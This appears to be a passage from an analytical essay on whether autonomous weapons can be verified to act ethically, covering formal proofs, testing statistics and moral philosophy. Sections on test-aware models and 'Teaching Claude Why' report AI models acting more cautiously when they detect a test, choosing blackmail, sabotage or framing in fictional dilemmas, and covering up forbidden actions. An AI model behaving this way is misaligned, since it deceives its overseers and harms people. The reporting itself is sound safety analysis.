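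The physical world has too many states for a model checker, so Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine and shrank the world to a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step, the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. A related tool that calculates probabilities found that one human never fell in and the other fell in about 72% of the time.

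The team did prove a narrower result, that if the robot believed a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, it never came to believe that the human had fallen into the hole. Even this result depended partly on the layout of the grid. Whenever both humans moved at once and the robot had to choose between them, the hole blocked its way to one of them. Otherwise, one would expect the robot to fail in those cases.

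For a second proof, which did not depend on the grid, the team isolated the engine and gave it four unnamed actions. Each action could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: a human falls in the hole, the robot falls in, a human has a collision, or the robot has one. That makes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible sets of predictions. The team used a model checker to cover them all and proved that the engine never selects an action predicted to send a human into the hole unless every other action is predicted to do the same.

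This property is much closer to what a weapon's makers would want, since it holds wherever the robot goes, but it concerns only predictions. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a human will stop at the edge, the engine can let that person fall without violating the property. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so a drone with the same design could choose a harmless move after which it could no longer turn away and had only harmful options.

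### An aircraft with only bad options

A veto doesn't help an aircraft whose brakes have failed on the runway, because it will hit something whichever way it goes. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed software for an unmanned civilian aircraft in such emergencies. The aircraft can turn left and damage itself and the runway lights, turn right and risk damaging itself and hitting a member of staff, or carry straight on towards an aircraft with people on board. The designers rank these harms. The software compares plans by the worst harm each one risks, breaks ties by comparing the remaining harms, and in this case turns left.

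The team used a different emergency for the proof, in which an intruder aircraft approaches head-on and turning right, as the rules of the air require, does not evade it. A separate planning program then offers three more plans: turn left, return to base or make an emergency landing. Each plan carries labels for the rules it would break and the collisions it would risk. The team let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so that any plan might succeed or fail. The model checker proved that whenever the chosen plan violates one of the ranked concerns, every untried alternative violates one at least as serious.

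Each property took 21 to 25 seconds to check on a desktop computer, and the search covered only 54 states. The team called the work preliminary and left open how well the method would scale. A later article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), reports a proof that the software chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) describes several ways the team varied the aircraft's situation. In one, they left the plans unnamed and tried every combination of violated concerns. In another, they fixed the plans but varied which ones were available, and checked that the aircraft landed on a road only when there was no field to land in.

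The aircraft proofs assume that the designers know every kind of situation in advance, that the aircraft is in only one at a time, and that people supply the ranking of harms. They also assume that the planner labels its plans correctly, which would be the hardest assumption to meet for a weapon. If a planner proposed an attack on a tank beside a block of flats and failed to label it as dangerous to the residents, the ethical software would treat the attack as harmless.

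### Reasoning, perception and specification

Suppose a drone carries the simple governor with three beliefs, and a farmer hidden from its camera is lying in a ditch beside an enemy vehicle. The governor does not believe that a civilian is present, so it permits fire. The farmer dies even though the proof was correct and the software behaved as proved.

The people near the vehicle need a different property:

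- □(civilian → ¬fire)

This says that the drone never fires when a civilian is actually present. It follows from the proved property only if we add another premise:

- □(civilian → *B*(civilian))

The added premise is that the governor believes a civilian is present whenever one is. A model checker that examines the governor can't establish this, because it depends on things outside the governor, such as cameras, smoke, clothing and ditches. If the drone has a probability *p* of missing a civilian who is present, the proof guarantees that the probability of it firing when a civilian is present is at most *p*. This bound is useful if *p* is tiny, but someone has to determine *p*.

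A wrongful attack can therefore come from at least three kinds of error:

- In a reasoning error, the governor believes that a civilian is present and permits fire anyway. The proof rules this out.
- In a perception error, the governor reasons correctly from a false belief, as it did about the farmer.
- In a specification error, the beliefs are true and the governor follows its rules, but the rules are wrong. This governor, for example, has no rule about surrender.

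After the decision, a missile may still veer off course, or a civilian may walk into the area while the missile is in flight. Verifying the decision-making component therefore establishes, in Fisher's words, "not what system does, but what it tries to do".

Even experts can make mistakes when specifying simple ethical rules. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a simulated smart home that was supposed to evacuate its occupants in a fire. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology which, among other things, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers gave the occupants' safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. At night, the occupants needed the lights on to find their way out. This made the lights a bad consequence used as the means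 to a good one, so the software ruled out the evacuation.

The software had applied the principle correctly, but the designers had not foreseen what it implied and could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher conclude that having the people affected read and approve a system's values is not enough. They recommend also checking scenarios in which the right action is clear, for example by trying to prove that the house always evacuates in a fire. Such checks can reveal a specification error without a complete definition of right and wrong, but only in scenarios that somebody has thought of. Engineers who forgot about surrender when they wrote a drone's rules may forget it again when they write the checks.

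A discrepancy in the earlier aircraft paper shows how easily a ranking can go wrong. In the brake failure, the text ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as the gravest harm and gives it the highest number, 4, but the printed code has the numbers in reverse. Under the paper's definition, a program with those numbers would steer straight at the manned aircraft. This is probably just a slip in a shortened listing, since the paper reports that the aircraft turned left. But a model checker used only to test whether the software followed its ranking would pass the reversed program. To catch the mistake, somebody would have to specify separately that the aircraft must not hit the manned aircraft to avoid the runway lights.

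### A governor with learned judgement

More recent designs let the governor learn some of its ethics from examples. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, propose one for robot arms. A small language model, trained on descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions, reads a written description of the arm's next task. The governor then calculates a risk score:

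- *R* = 0.6*p* + 0.2*U* + 0.2*V*

Here *p* is the model's estimated probability that the task is unsafe, *U* measures its uncertainty, and *V* is the variance of the probabilities it assigns. If the score is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position.

It is easy to prove that this governor never permits a task whose score reaches the threshold, because one line of the program ensures it. But that doesn't prove the score is right, and on examples held back from training, the language model classed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable actions, about a third, as acceptable. The paper lists formal conditions for compliance among its contributions, but the threshold rule is the only one it sets out. Its evaluation also used written descriptions of simulated tasks, so it didn't test whether the governor could detect a person walking within reach of the arm.

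### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, formal verification of most real software was impractical because it took years of expert work. AI has changed that, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines.

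Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker goes through an AI-written proof and rejects any invalid step, so it doesn't matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense. This suits the computer-checkable proofs that Englert and colleagues want from weapons producers, because a government could run the checker without reading every line or trusting the AI that wrote the proof.

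EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 test programs running on a mathematical model of a particular kind of computer. The proofs establish that each program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. Such an input can contain more than 500 million bits, so no one could test every possibility, and the proofs show how much engineers can gain by reasoning about a program instead.

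Proofs are also reaching more common hardware. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers the complete run of a program on x86, a widely used family of processors. Because the proof concerns the instructions that the processor executes, it holds even if there is a bug in the compiler, the software that translates source code into those instructions.

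Proofs that take little work to produce could remove many errors from a weapon's reasoning. A governor that crashes halfway through a check can't veto anything, so it is worth proving that it never crashes. Engineers could also prove the governor correct again when commanders change the rules of engagement between missions. Nobody has yet demonstrated this for a complete weapon, but the effort required is becoming a weaker excuse for not trying.

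Specification errors are harder to remove. Anthropic's project had an unusual advantage because the libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on generated inputs to see whether it fails. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the team automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. "Does not crash" means much the same for every library, but no ready-made tests exist for "does not cause excessive harm to civilians".

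Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the limiting steps. They write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the remaining work being difficult, but the smart home example supports their argument. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology, but also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

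Proofs that take little effort can still help people find some specification errors. While trying to prove that the libraries were safe, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, according to OpenNET. A weapon's makers could similarly try to prove hundreds of statements about clear cases, such as "never attack a crew that you believe is surrendering", and investigate each failure. This would not settle cases where people disagree about what the weapon should do.

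Proofs do the least to prevent perception errors. An AI could prove that a drone's vision software never crashes and does its arithmetic correctly, but the software could still mistake a farmer for a soldier. To prove that it recognises civilians, engineers would first need an exact statement of which patterns of pixels show a civilian. Nobody knows how to write one, so engineers train the software on examples instead.

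## Can testing show that a weapon which has learned from data will act rightly?

Testing can show that a weapon which has learned from data seldom fails in conditions like those of the test. But real battles often differ from the test, and even a long run of successes does not rule out rare failures. Tests are most informative about a weapon with a narrow task in a place without civilians, because that weapon has the fewest ways to kill the wrong person.

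### Why nobody can read a learned weapon's rules

A lawyer can read the prohibitions in Arkin's governor and ask what happens if a target is near a hospital, but nobody can do this with vision software that has learned from examples. Such software is a neural network, whose arithmetic depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers feed it photographs that people have labelled "soldier" or "farmer", and a training program repeatedly changes each weight slightly to reduce the errors. The trained network labels most of the photographs correctly, but its weights are a very long list of numbers, with no written rule about rifles, uniforms or raised hands that a model checker could compare with a specification.

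Mathematicians can still prove some things about a network. The most common kind of proof shows that a label is stable under small changes to one image. Let *x*₀ be a particular photograph and *ε* a small change in brightness. The property is:

- For every image *x* in which no pixel differs from *x*₀ by more than *ε*, the network gives *x* the same label as *x*₀.

A toy network that takes two pixels as input shows how such a proof works. It computes the score 2*a* − *b* from their brightnesses, *a* and *b*, and labels the picture "vehicle" if the score is positive. In one photograph *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, so the score is 0.9. If each pixel may change by up to 0.05, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.75, which is still positive, so no change of this size can alter the label. For a real network, software carries ranges like these through every layer. The ranges tend to become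 too wide, so the quicker methods often fail to prove that a label is stable even when it is. Exact methods avoid this but need far more computation.

These proofs protect against faint interference calculated to fool the network. They don't show that the original label was right, so a network can provably keep labelling a farmer as a soldier despite such interference. If the farmer turns sideways or smoke drifts past, the picture changes far more than *ε* allows. Engineers can extend the proofs to some changes they can write as formulas, such as dimmer light or a slight rotation, but not to all the ways a farmer can look.

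### How many clean trials are enough?

Since proofs cover so little of what a learned weapon may meet, its makers have to rely mainly on tests. If a drone acts wrongly in a fraction *p* of situations, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Testers commonly ask how large *p* could be before a clean run would have less than a 5% chance of happening:

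- (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean trials. If the drone fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

The bound shrinks as the number of trials grows but never reaches zero, so a clean record can support a claim of reliability but not a guarantee. The average can also hide a serious weakness. If only 30 of the 30,000 trials involve someone surrendering, those 30 are the only direct evidence about surrender. Even if the drone passes all of them, the results are compatible with it killing nearly one in ten of the people who surrender to it. Retraining also changes the network's weights, so testers can't assume that the results for one version apply to the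 next.

### When half the targets are civilians

Even a correct accuracy figure can give a false impression of how safe a weapon is. Imagine a drone over a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are combatants. Its classifier, the software that sorts people into the two groups, labels 99% of combatants and 99% of civilians correctly. It therefore flags 99 of the 100 combatants. But it also flags 1% of the 9,900 civilians, which is another 99 people. Half of the people it flags are civilians:

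- *P*(combatant, given a flag) = (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5

The result depends heavily on what share of the people in the area are combatants. If only one person in 1,000 were a combatant, about 91% of the people flagged would be civilians. With the same classifier, that figure would fall to 1% on a stretch of front where half the people were combatants.

To bring the civilian share down to 1% in the town, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 10,000. Showing that it is this accurate would take 30,000 trials with civilians without an error. Requiring two flags before firing would reduce the number of civilians flagged from 99 to about one only if the errors were independent, but a farmer whose rake resembles a rifle in one frame of video probably still looks armed in the next.

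### How a battlefield differs from a test site

The 3/*n* rule requires trials that are independent and representative of the situations in which the weapon will be used. Both conditions are hard to meet. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested detection software on 3,316 frames of new military footage, but the frames came from only 80 videos. Neighbouring frames show the same people in the same light. A detector that made no mistakes would have passed closer to 80 independent trials than 3,316, so the bound on its failure rate would be about 4% instead of 0.1%.

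A team that included researchers from arms makers such as Rheinmetall and Kongsberg tested publicly available detectors that had learned mainly from civilian images. The test footage came from France and Norway, and in some of it snow, rain or trees obscured the view. The detectors had to find people and vehicles, but they did not have to tell tanks from vans. The best detector scored nearly 30% in average precision, a measure with a maximum of 100% that falls when a detector misses objects or reports things that are not there.

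A weapon's makers would do better than this by training on military images, as the team recommends. But in the study, extra training on civilian drone footage made the detectors better at aerial views and worse at views from the ground. Improving a weapon for one setting may therefore make it less reliable in another.

High test scores can also come from the wrong cues. Modern networks correctly identify the vehicle about 99% of the time on a standard collection of radar images showing ten types of military vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports an experiment in which a network was trained and tested on the same images with the middle blacked out, leaving only a thin border of ground. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Earlier researchers had found that the ground looks much the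 same in the collection's training and test images, so a network can score well by recognising the ground.

This shortcut fails when the background changes. Shaya trained a network to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle on sandstone and bare soil. It scored 96.8% on further images from those places, but only 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Blacking out everything except the vehicle raised the score to 30.8%, so the new backgrounds had caused some of the errors. Naming one of 40 types is harder than most of what distinction requires, and guessing would score only 2.5%. Still, a tester who had images only from the original places would have had no warning of the drop.

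A new viewing angle also reduced accuracy. With the amount of training data held fixed, accuracy averaged 57% when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, and 26% when the gap was 45 degrees. In another experiment, most vehicle types had training images at the test angle but a few did not. At a 45-degree gap, the network recognised only 9% of the images of those few types and labelled most of them as types it had seen from that angle. In the same way, a network could label an ambulance as a troop carrier if its training images showed ambulances only from the side.

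Testers can look for such gaps if they know what data a network learned from. An army that buys its recognition software may not know, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) warns that not knowing makes weaknesses harder to identify. The paper lists smoke, camouflage and bad weather among the common battlefield conditions that can make vision software less accurate.

An enemy can also create conditions that no test included. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists electronic jamming and adversarial perturbations, which are small changes designed to fool a network, among the things radar recognition has to withstand. If a paint pattern that makes a drone fire by mistake occurs by chance once in a million situations, testers who run 30,000 trials have a 97% chance of never seeing it. An enemy who captures a drone can search for the pattern on a computer. If the enemy then paints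 it on civilian cars to discredit the drone's owners, the mistake happens daily.

Enemies can defeat a network without any such research. If soldiers start travelling in farm lorries, the link the network learned between farm lorries and farmers no longer holds. The army can retrain the network to treat farm lorries as targets, but doing so puts the farmers in danger.

### Models that behave differently under test

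Defence ministries are exploring large language models for planning and crisis advice. These models can behave very differently depending on how someone describes the situation, including whether the description mentions a test. A radar classifier, by contrast, labels an image the same way in a test as in use.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises in which three models played the leaders of rival states. On each turn a model picked an action from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which scored 1,000. In games with no deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached a median peak of 175, in the range of nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, its median peak was 900, above the level at which leaders threaten strategic nuclear strikes. A tester who had run only the open-ended games would have thought the model restrained. The deadlines came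 with different storylines, as Payne acknowledges, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference, and 21 games is a small sample. But whichever feature of the scenarios was responsible, the open-ended games alone would not have shown the tester how the model acted in the others.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had 20 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5, rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times with no mention of a test, and ten times with an added sentence announcing a test for alignment with human values. The added sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell.

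The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, while with it, the number of civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. This was mainly because success and domestic support counted for less; the weight of civilian victims did not clearly increase overall. The results show that a tester who announces an ethics test may get a more cautious answer than a commander would, though the scenarios were far too simple to show how a model would behave in a real headquarters.

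Models can often recognise a test without being told about it, so concealing the test may not be enough. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Anthropic's standard tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions. When researchers partly suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%, so running more of the original tests would have made the testers more confident in the wrong figure.

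These results give some support to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which argues that no one can verify whether an advanced model in military use would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. That is true if verifying means ruling such decisions out. Tests can still reveal some dangerous tendencies, as Payne's did. Such a finding is a good reason to keep a model away from weapons, though passing the tests is only a weak reason to trust it.

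### Does ethical training carry over to new situations?

Nobody can test every situation, so developers want a model to learn ethical behaviour that carries over to new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied whether this happens with Anthropic's Claude models, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Before extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action 22% of the time.

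The team trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits of its behaviour. A weapon's maker could make the same mistake by training a drone on its acceptance test. The drone would pass, but the buyer would learn little from its score about how it would behave elsewhere.

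Training carried over much better when the examples showed an AI giving thoughtful advice to a human user who faced the dilemma. The team needed only about a twenty-eighth as much of this data to match the best result on the fictional dilemmas, even though the examples were quite unlike the test. The model also did better on a broader assessment. So a model can learn something from ethical discussion that affects its own actions, which is encouraging for training machines to behave well in unfamiliar situations.

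This result still falls far short of an assurance about killing. A failure rate of 1% is a hundred times higher than 1 in 10,000, and none of the dilemmas involved choosing whom to attack. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss situations in which Claude would cause harm. They also do not fully understand why some of their methods work, which limits how well they can predict the effects in new settings.

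Anthropic's later experience is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. AI systems including Claude have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so testers can learn less by reading it. The team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Ethical training evidently generalises widely in some cases, but developers can't yet predict how far it will generalise in a new one.

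### A narrow task in a place without civilians

Defenders of autonomous weapons can accept all of this and still deny that it justifies a general objection to them. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that we should measure how reliably particular people can do a particular task with a weapon in a particular place, rather than call the weapon itself reliable or unreliable. A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, and less often for a marine who keeps it clean than for a novice.

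The article's best example is the anti-radiation missile, which flies towards the strongest radio source in its field of view. It generally can't tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter, but its behaviour is easy to predict. If it destroys a civilian transmitter, the people who launched it into an area with civilian transmitters are at fault. By the same reasoning, an army might responsibly send autonomous drones to clear an enemy trench, within fixed boundaries and for a short time. Artillery crews may already shell a trench without judging each shell separately.

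The article also answers the objection that nobody can trust an opaque system by pointing out that combat dogs and human soldiers are opaque too, and armies rely on both. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks opacity alone disqualifies a system. But armies have long experience of how dogs and soldiers fail, and networks can fail in ways that are much harder to anticipate. For example, a soldier who scored 99% at recognising tanks would be unlikely to score 73% with the tanks removed.

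Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, likewise treats unpredictability as a matter of degree. He thinks it may be acceptable if the weapon cannot learn during its mission, has a short range, a small warhead and good sensor data, and operates in an area that civilians left long ago. He would still ban weapons that run without human supervision, and he allows only some of those that a person can stop.

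Restrictions like these make testing more useful. If a trench holds 1,000 soldiers and one civilian, a drone that flagged everyone as a soldier would be wrong about only one person in 1,001. The low error rate would come from the commander's knowledge of the trench, since the drone would not have to tell soldiers from civilians. Testers could then concentrate on simpler behaviour, such as whether the drone stays inside its boundaries when someone jams its navigation, and repeat those trials in realistic conditions.

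But if reliability depends on the place and the crew, so do the test results. Thirty thousand error-free trials with expert operators in a forest provide little evidence of how the weapon will perform with conscripts in a city. The commander's information can also go out of date. Villagers may take shelter in an abandoned trench, just as the tanks in the earlier example moved next to a block of flats before the drones arrived.

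Even a trench without civilians can contain soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and the comparison with artillery is weakest in these cases. Gunners several kilometres away can't see a soldier raise his hands, and couldn't stop a shell in flight if they did. A drone a few metres away can film him, so its software will either recognise the gesture or attack someone who has given up. To show that it recognises surrender reliably, testers would need thousands of independent, realistic trials, including some with soldiers who are half hidden by smoke, too badly hurt to lift both arms, or still holding a rifle.

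## Can the judgement that killing requires be written down or learned?

A drone that could always tell farmers from soldiers and recognise a surrender would still have to judge whether an attack was worth the deaths it would cause. Many philosophers doubt that anyone can write rules that answer such questions correctly in every case. Language models have learned to discuss moral cases well without a list of moral rules, but nobody has a complete specification of right judgement to check them against. Learning may therefore improve a weapon's judgement, but it can't guarantee that the weapon will always judge correctly.

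### Can moral judgement be turned into rules?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised two objections to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They wanted objections that would hold however good the technology became. One of them concerns codifiability, the possibility of stating moral judgement as rules that anyone could apply without further moral judgement:

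1. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
2. A machine can only follow a code.
3. Therefore, a machine cannot replicate moral judgement.

This matters for war because Purves and his colleagues hold that combatants must be capable of moral judgement. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), they treat the premise about machines as fairly obvious and concentrate on the premise about morality.

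They draw on John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however carefully someone wrote down what virtue requires, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". For example, following the rule "never attack an ambulance" seems wrong if fighters fill an ambulance with explosives and drive it at a crowded checkpoint, so we add an exception for ambulances used as weapons. But following that exception may seem wrong if there is a wounded child in the back and the people at the checkpoint have time to run. We can add an exception to the exception, but if McDowell is right, there will always be more cases that the rules get wrong.

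Jonathan Dancy goes further and defends moral particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles at all, because a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case can count against it in another. For example, someone's enjoyment of an activity is usually a reason to let them do it, but a torturer's enjoyment makes the torture worse. *Can Morality Be Codified* defends another extreme form of particularism, and argues that four ways of codifying morality with principles all fail.

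W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, believed in general duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people. But he thought that these duties often conflict and that no formula ranks them, so a person can only study the situation and form an opinion about which duty matters most in it.

Ross's view is enough to support the objection to autonomous weapons, because a machine that had all the right principles but no way to weigh them could not decide whether to fire. The objection does not need Dancy's view, which many philosophers reject.

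In one sense, though, a weapon's moral judgements must be codifiable. A drone's sensors can produce only a finite number of descriptions of a scene, so in principle people could judge each description and store the verdicts in a table for the drone to look up. In practice, the table would need far more entries than anyone could write, and somebody would have to exercise moral judgement on each one. The premise that moral judgement cannot be codified is therefore most plausible as a claim about what people can write down. Purves and his colleagues wanted a stronger claim, because they meant their objection to hold for every possible machine.

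### Putting a number on "excessive"

Purves and his colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. Someone who takes a farmer for a soldier makes an empirical mistake, and someone who makes a sound decision but fires too late makes a practical one. Someone who knows the facts and still decides wrongly makes a moral mistake. Purves and his colleagues accept that machines may come to make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers do, but argue that machines would continue to make moral ones.

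Proportionality is a good test of this claim, because an attacker can know all the facts about an attack and still misjudge whether the civilian harm is excessive. The rule compares civilian lives with military advantage, which have no common unit, and it gives no number at which harm becomes excessive. A programmer who wanted a drone to apply it could write:

- Permit the attack only if *H* ≤ *k* × *V*.

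Here *H* is the expected civilian harm, *V* is the military value of the target, and *k* is the amount of harm that is acceptable for each unit of value. The programmer would have to supply at least four things that the rule leaves open:

1. A measure of harm. An attack can kill people, maim them, destroy their homes or cut off the power to a hospital. Somebody has to decide how much each of these adds to *H*.
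2. A measure of military value. A tank that blocks the only bridge is worth more than the same tank without fuel, so *V* depends on the commander's plans and the state of the battle.
3. The exchange rate *k*, which fixes how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify.
4. A way to handle uncertainty. The program could use the average outcome, the worst plausible outcome or something in between.

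Suppose a strike on the tank beside the block of flats has a 10% chance of bringing down the building and killing 40 residents, and otherwise will kill one passer-by. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9. If the tank is worth 5 points and *k* is one death per point, the limit is 5 deaths and the drone attacks. If *k* is 0.9, the limit is 4.5 and it holds fire. A program that used the worst outcome, 40 deaths, would hold fire with either value of *k*. The programmer could not work out which version is right from any further information about the tank or the flats.

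Arkin's governor used a table instead of a formula, but each entry set the same kind of exchange rate, and the table placed no limit on *k* at the highest level of military necessity.

So it is easy to write a program that computes proportionality, but hard to make its answer right in cases the programmer did not foresee. If a ceasefire begins in an hour, for example, destroying the tank may achieve almost nothing, even though the program gives it the same 5 points as yesterday. The programmer can add a variable for ceasefires, but then it may matter that the enemy broke the last three.

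### Is a crude code good enough?

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) defends writing such rules into machines. He imagines a machine that sentences criminals. A person interviews the offender and rates his remorse from one to ten, and the machine gives lighter sentences for higher ratings. MacIntosh suggests that we might find this good enough, though it sounds much too crude, because law and morality allow a wide range of acceptable answers. He also imagines "WebGeneral", a program that authorises or forbids a mission based on platoon leaders' answers about the risk to soldiers, the risk to civilians and the importance of the target.

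One of his main reasons is that people administer rules badly because they are partial, get tired and take revenge. Programmers are fallible too, but they can work without the pressure of battle, consult people with different interests and have others check the result for bias. A machine only has to do its own job at least as well as a fallible person would. It doesn't have to master all of morality, just as a detective doesn't have to know how to select a jury.

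MacIntosh is right that there is often more than one acceptable answer, and this makes a guarantee easier to give. A guarantee requires only that every action be acceptable, so if any value of *k* between 0.5 and 2 is defensible, the programmer doesn't have to find the perfect one. But this doesn't help when the formula leaves out something important, such as the ceasefire. WebGeneral also relies on a platoon leader to rate the target's importance, which is part of the judgement the code was supposed to replace, and an autonomous weapon has nobody to ask once it is in action.

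A strict rule makes better use of this latitude. Suppose the drone may attack only if it expects no civilian harm. It then needs no exchange rate, and if its information is accurate, it will never launch a disproportionate attack. But it will sometimes hold fire when it ought to attack, for instance if the tank beside the flats is shelling a school. So even if moral judgement as a whole cannot be codified, engineers may be able to write a code that prevents one kind of wrongful killing. That code could not guarantee that the drone acts rightly when holding fire would be wrong.

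### Learning without a list of rules

Machine learning challenges the premise that a machine can only follow a code. Purves and his colleagues rely on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer needs a list of explicit instructions and that no such list could capture people's tacit, intuitive knowledge. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that programmers can give a machine a large set of sample cases and let it work out its own principles. MacIntosh similarly argues that a robot might learn to copy our moral reactions even if we cannot explain them.

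The premise is ambiguous because "code" can mean either the instructions a machine executes or a set of moral rules. A neural network follows instructions, but they specify arithmetic, and none of them is a rule about when it is right to kill. A human brain also works according to the laws of chemistry, and nobody concludes from this that people can judge only by applying moral rules. If moral judgement cannot be codified, then nobody can write it down, but a machine might still learn it.

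Groff and Symons (2023) argue in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* that *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, depends neither on rules nor on generalisation. On this view, a network would lack practical wisdom even if nobody had given it any rules, because it generalises from its training cases. Generalising is dangerous because a new case can resemble many old ones in every respect that the network responds to and still differ in the one respect that matters. But Groff and Symons are asking whether a machine can be virtuous. A machine without virtue could still judge correctly, and researchers can test how often it does.

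### How well do language models judge moral cases?

Some early efforts treated moral judgement as predicting what people would say. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a system whose answers to moral questions struck many people as intuitive. Critics objected that its data came from a narrow group of people, and that its makers had not clearly separated describing people's moral opinions from offering moral guidance.

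Current models do much better. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes them as "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". Some of the best evidence for this optimism concerns *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote a checklist of the points that a good analysis should cover, and strong models scored only about 60% to 75%.

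Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that those scores were misleadingly low. The philosophers had written checklists, while the models had written free-form answers that might leave out points they could have made. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists too. On 100 of the dilemmas, the checklists of three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included. They also had AI models rewrite the 44% of the philosophers' items that seemed too specific, and the average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

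The rewriting is weaker evidence than the checklist comparison, since more general items are usually easier to satisfy. After the change, the smallest of the 13 models scored 89.0 and the best scored 91.8, which suggests that the test mainly rewards mentioning the right considerations. Even small models can do that, but a drone beside a block of flats has to weigh those considerations. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that checklists cannot fully test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it.

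Tests also tend to make the first step too easy. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that many tests present scenarios with the moral features already highlighted. On a battlefield, no description mentions the wounded child in the ambulance, so the machine has to notice her and recognise that she matters.

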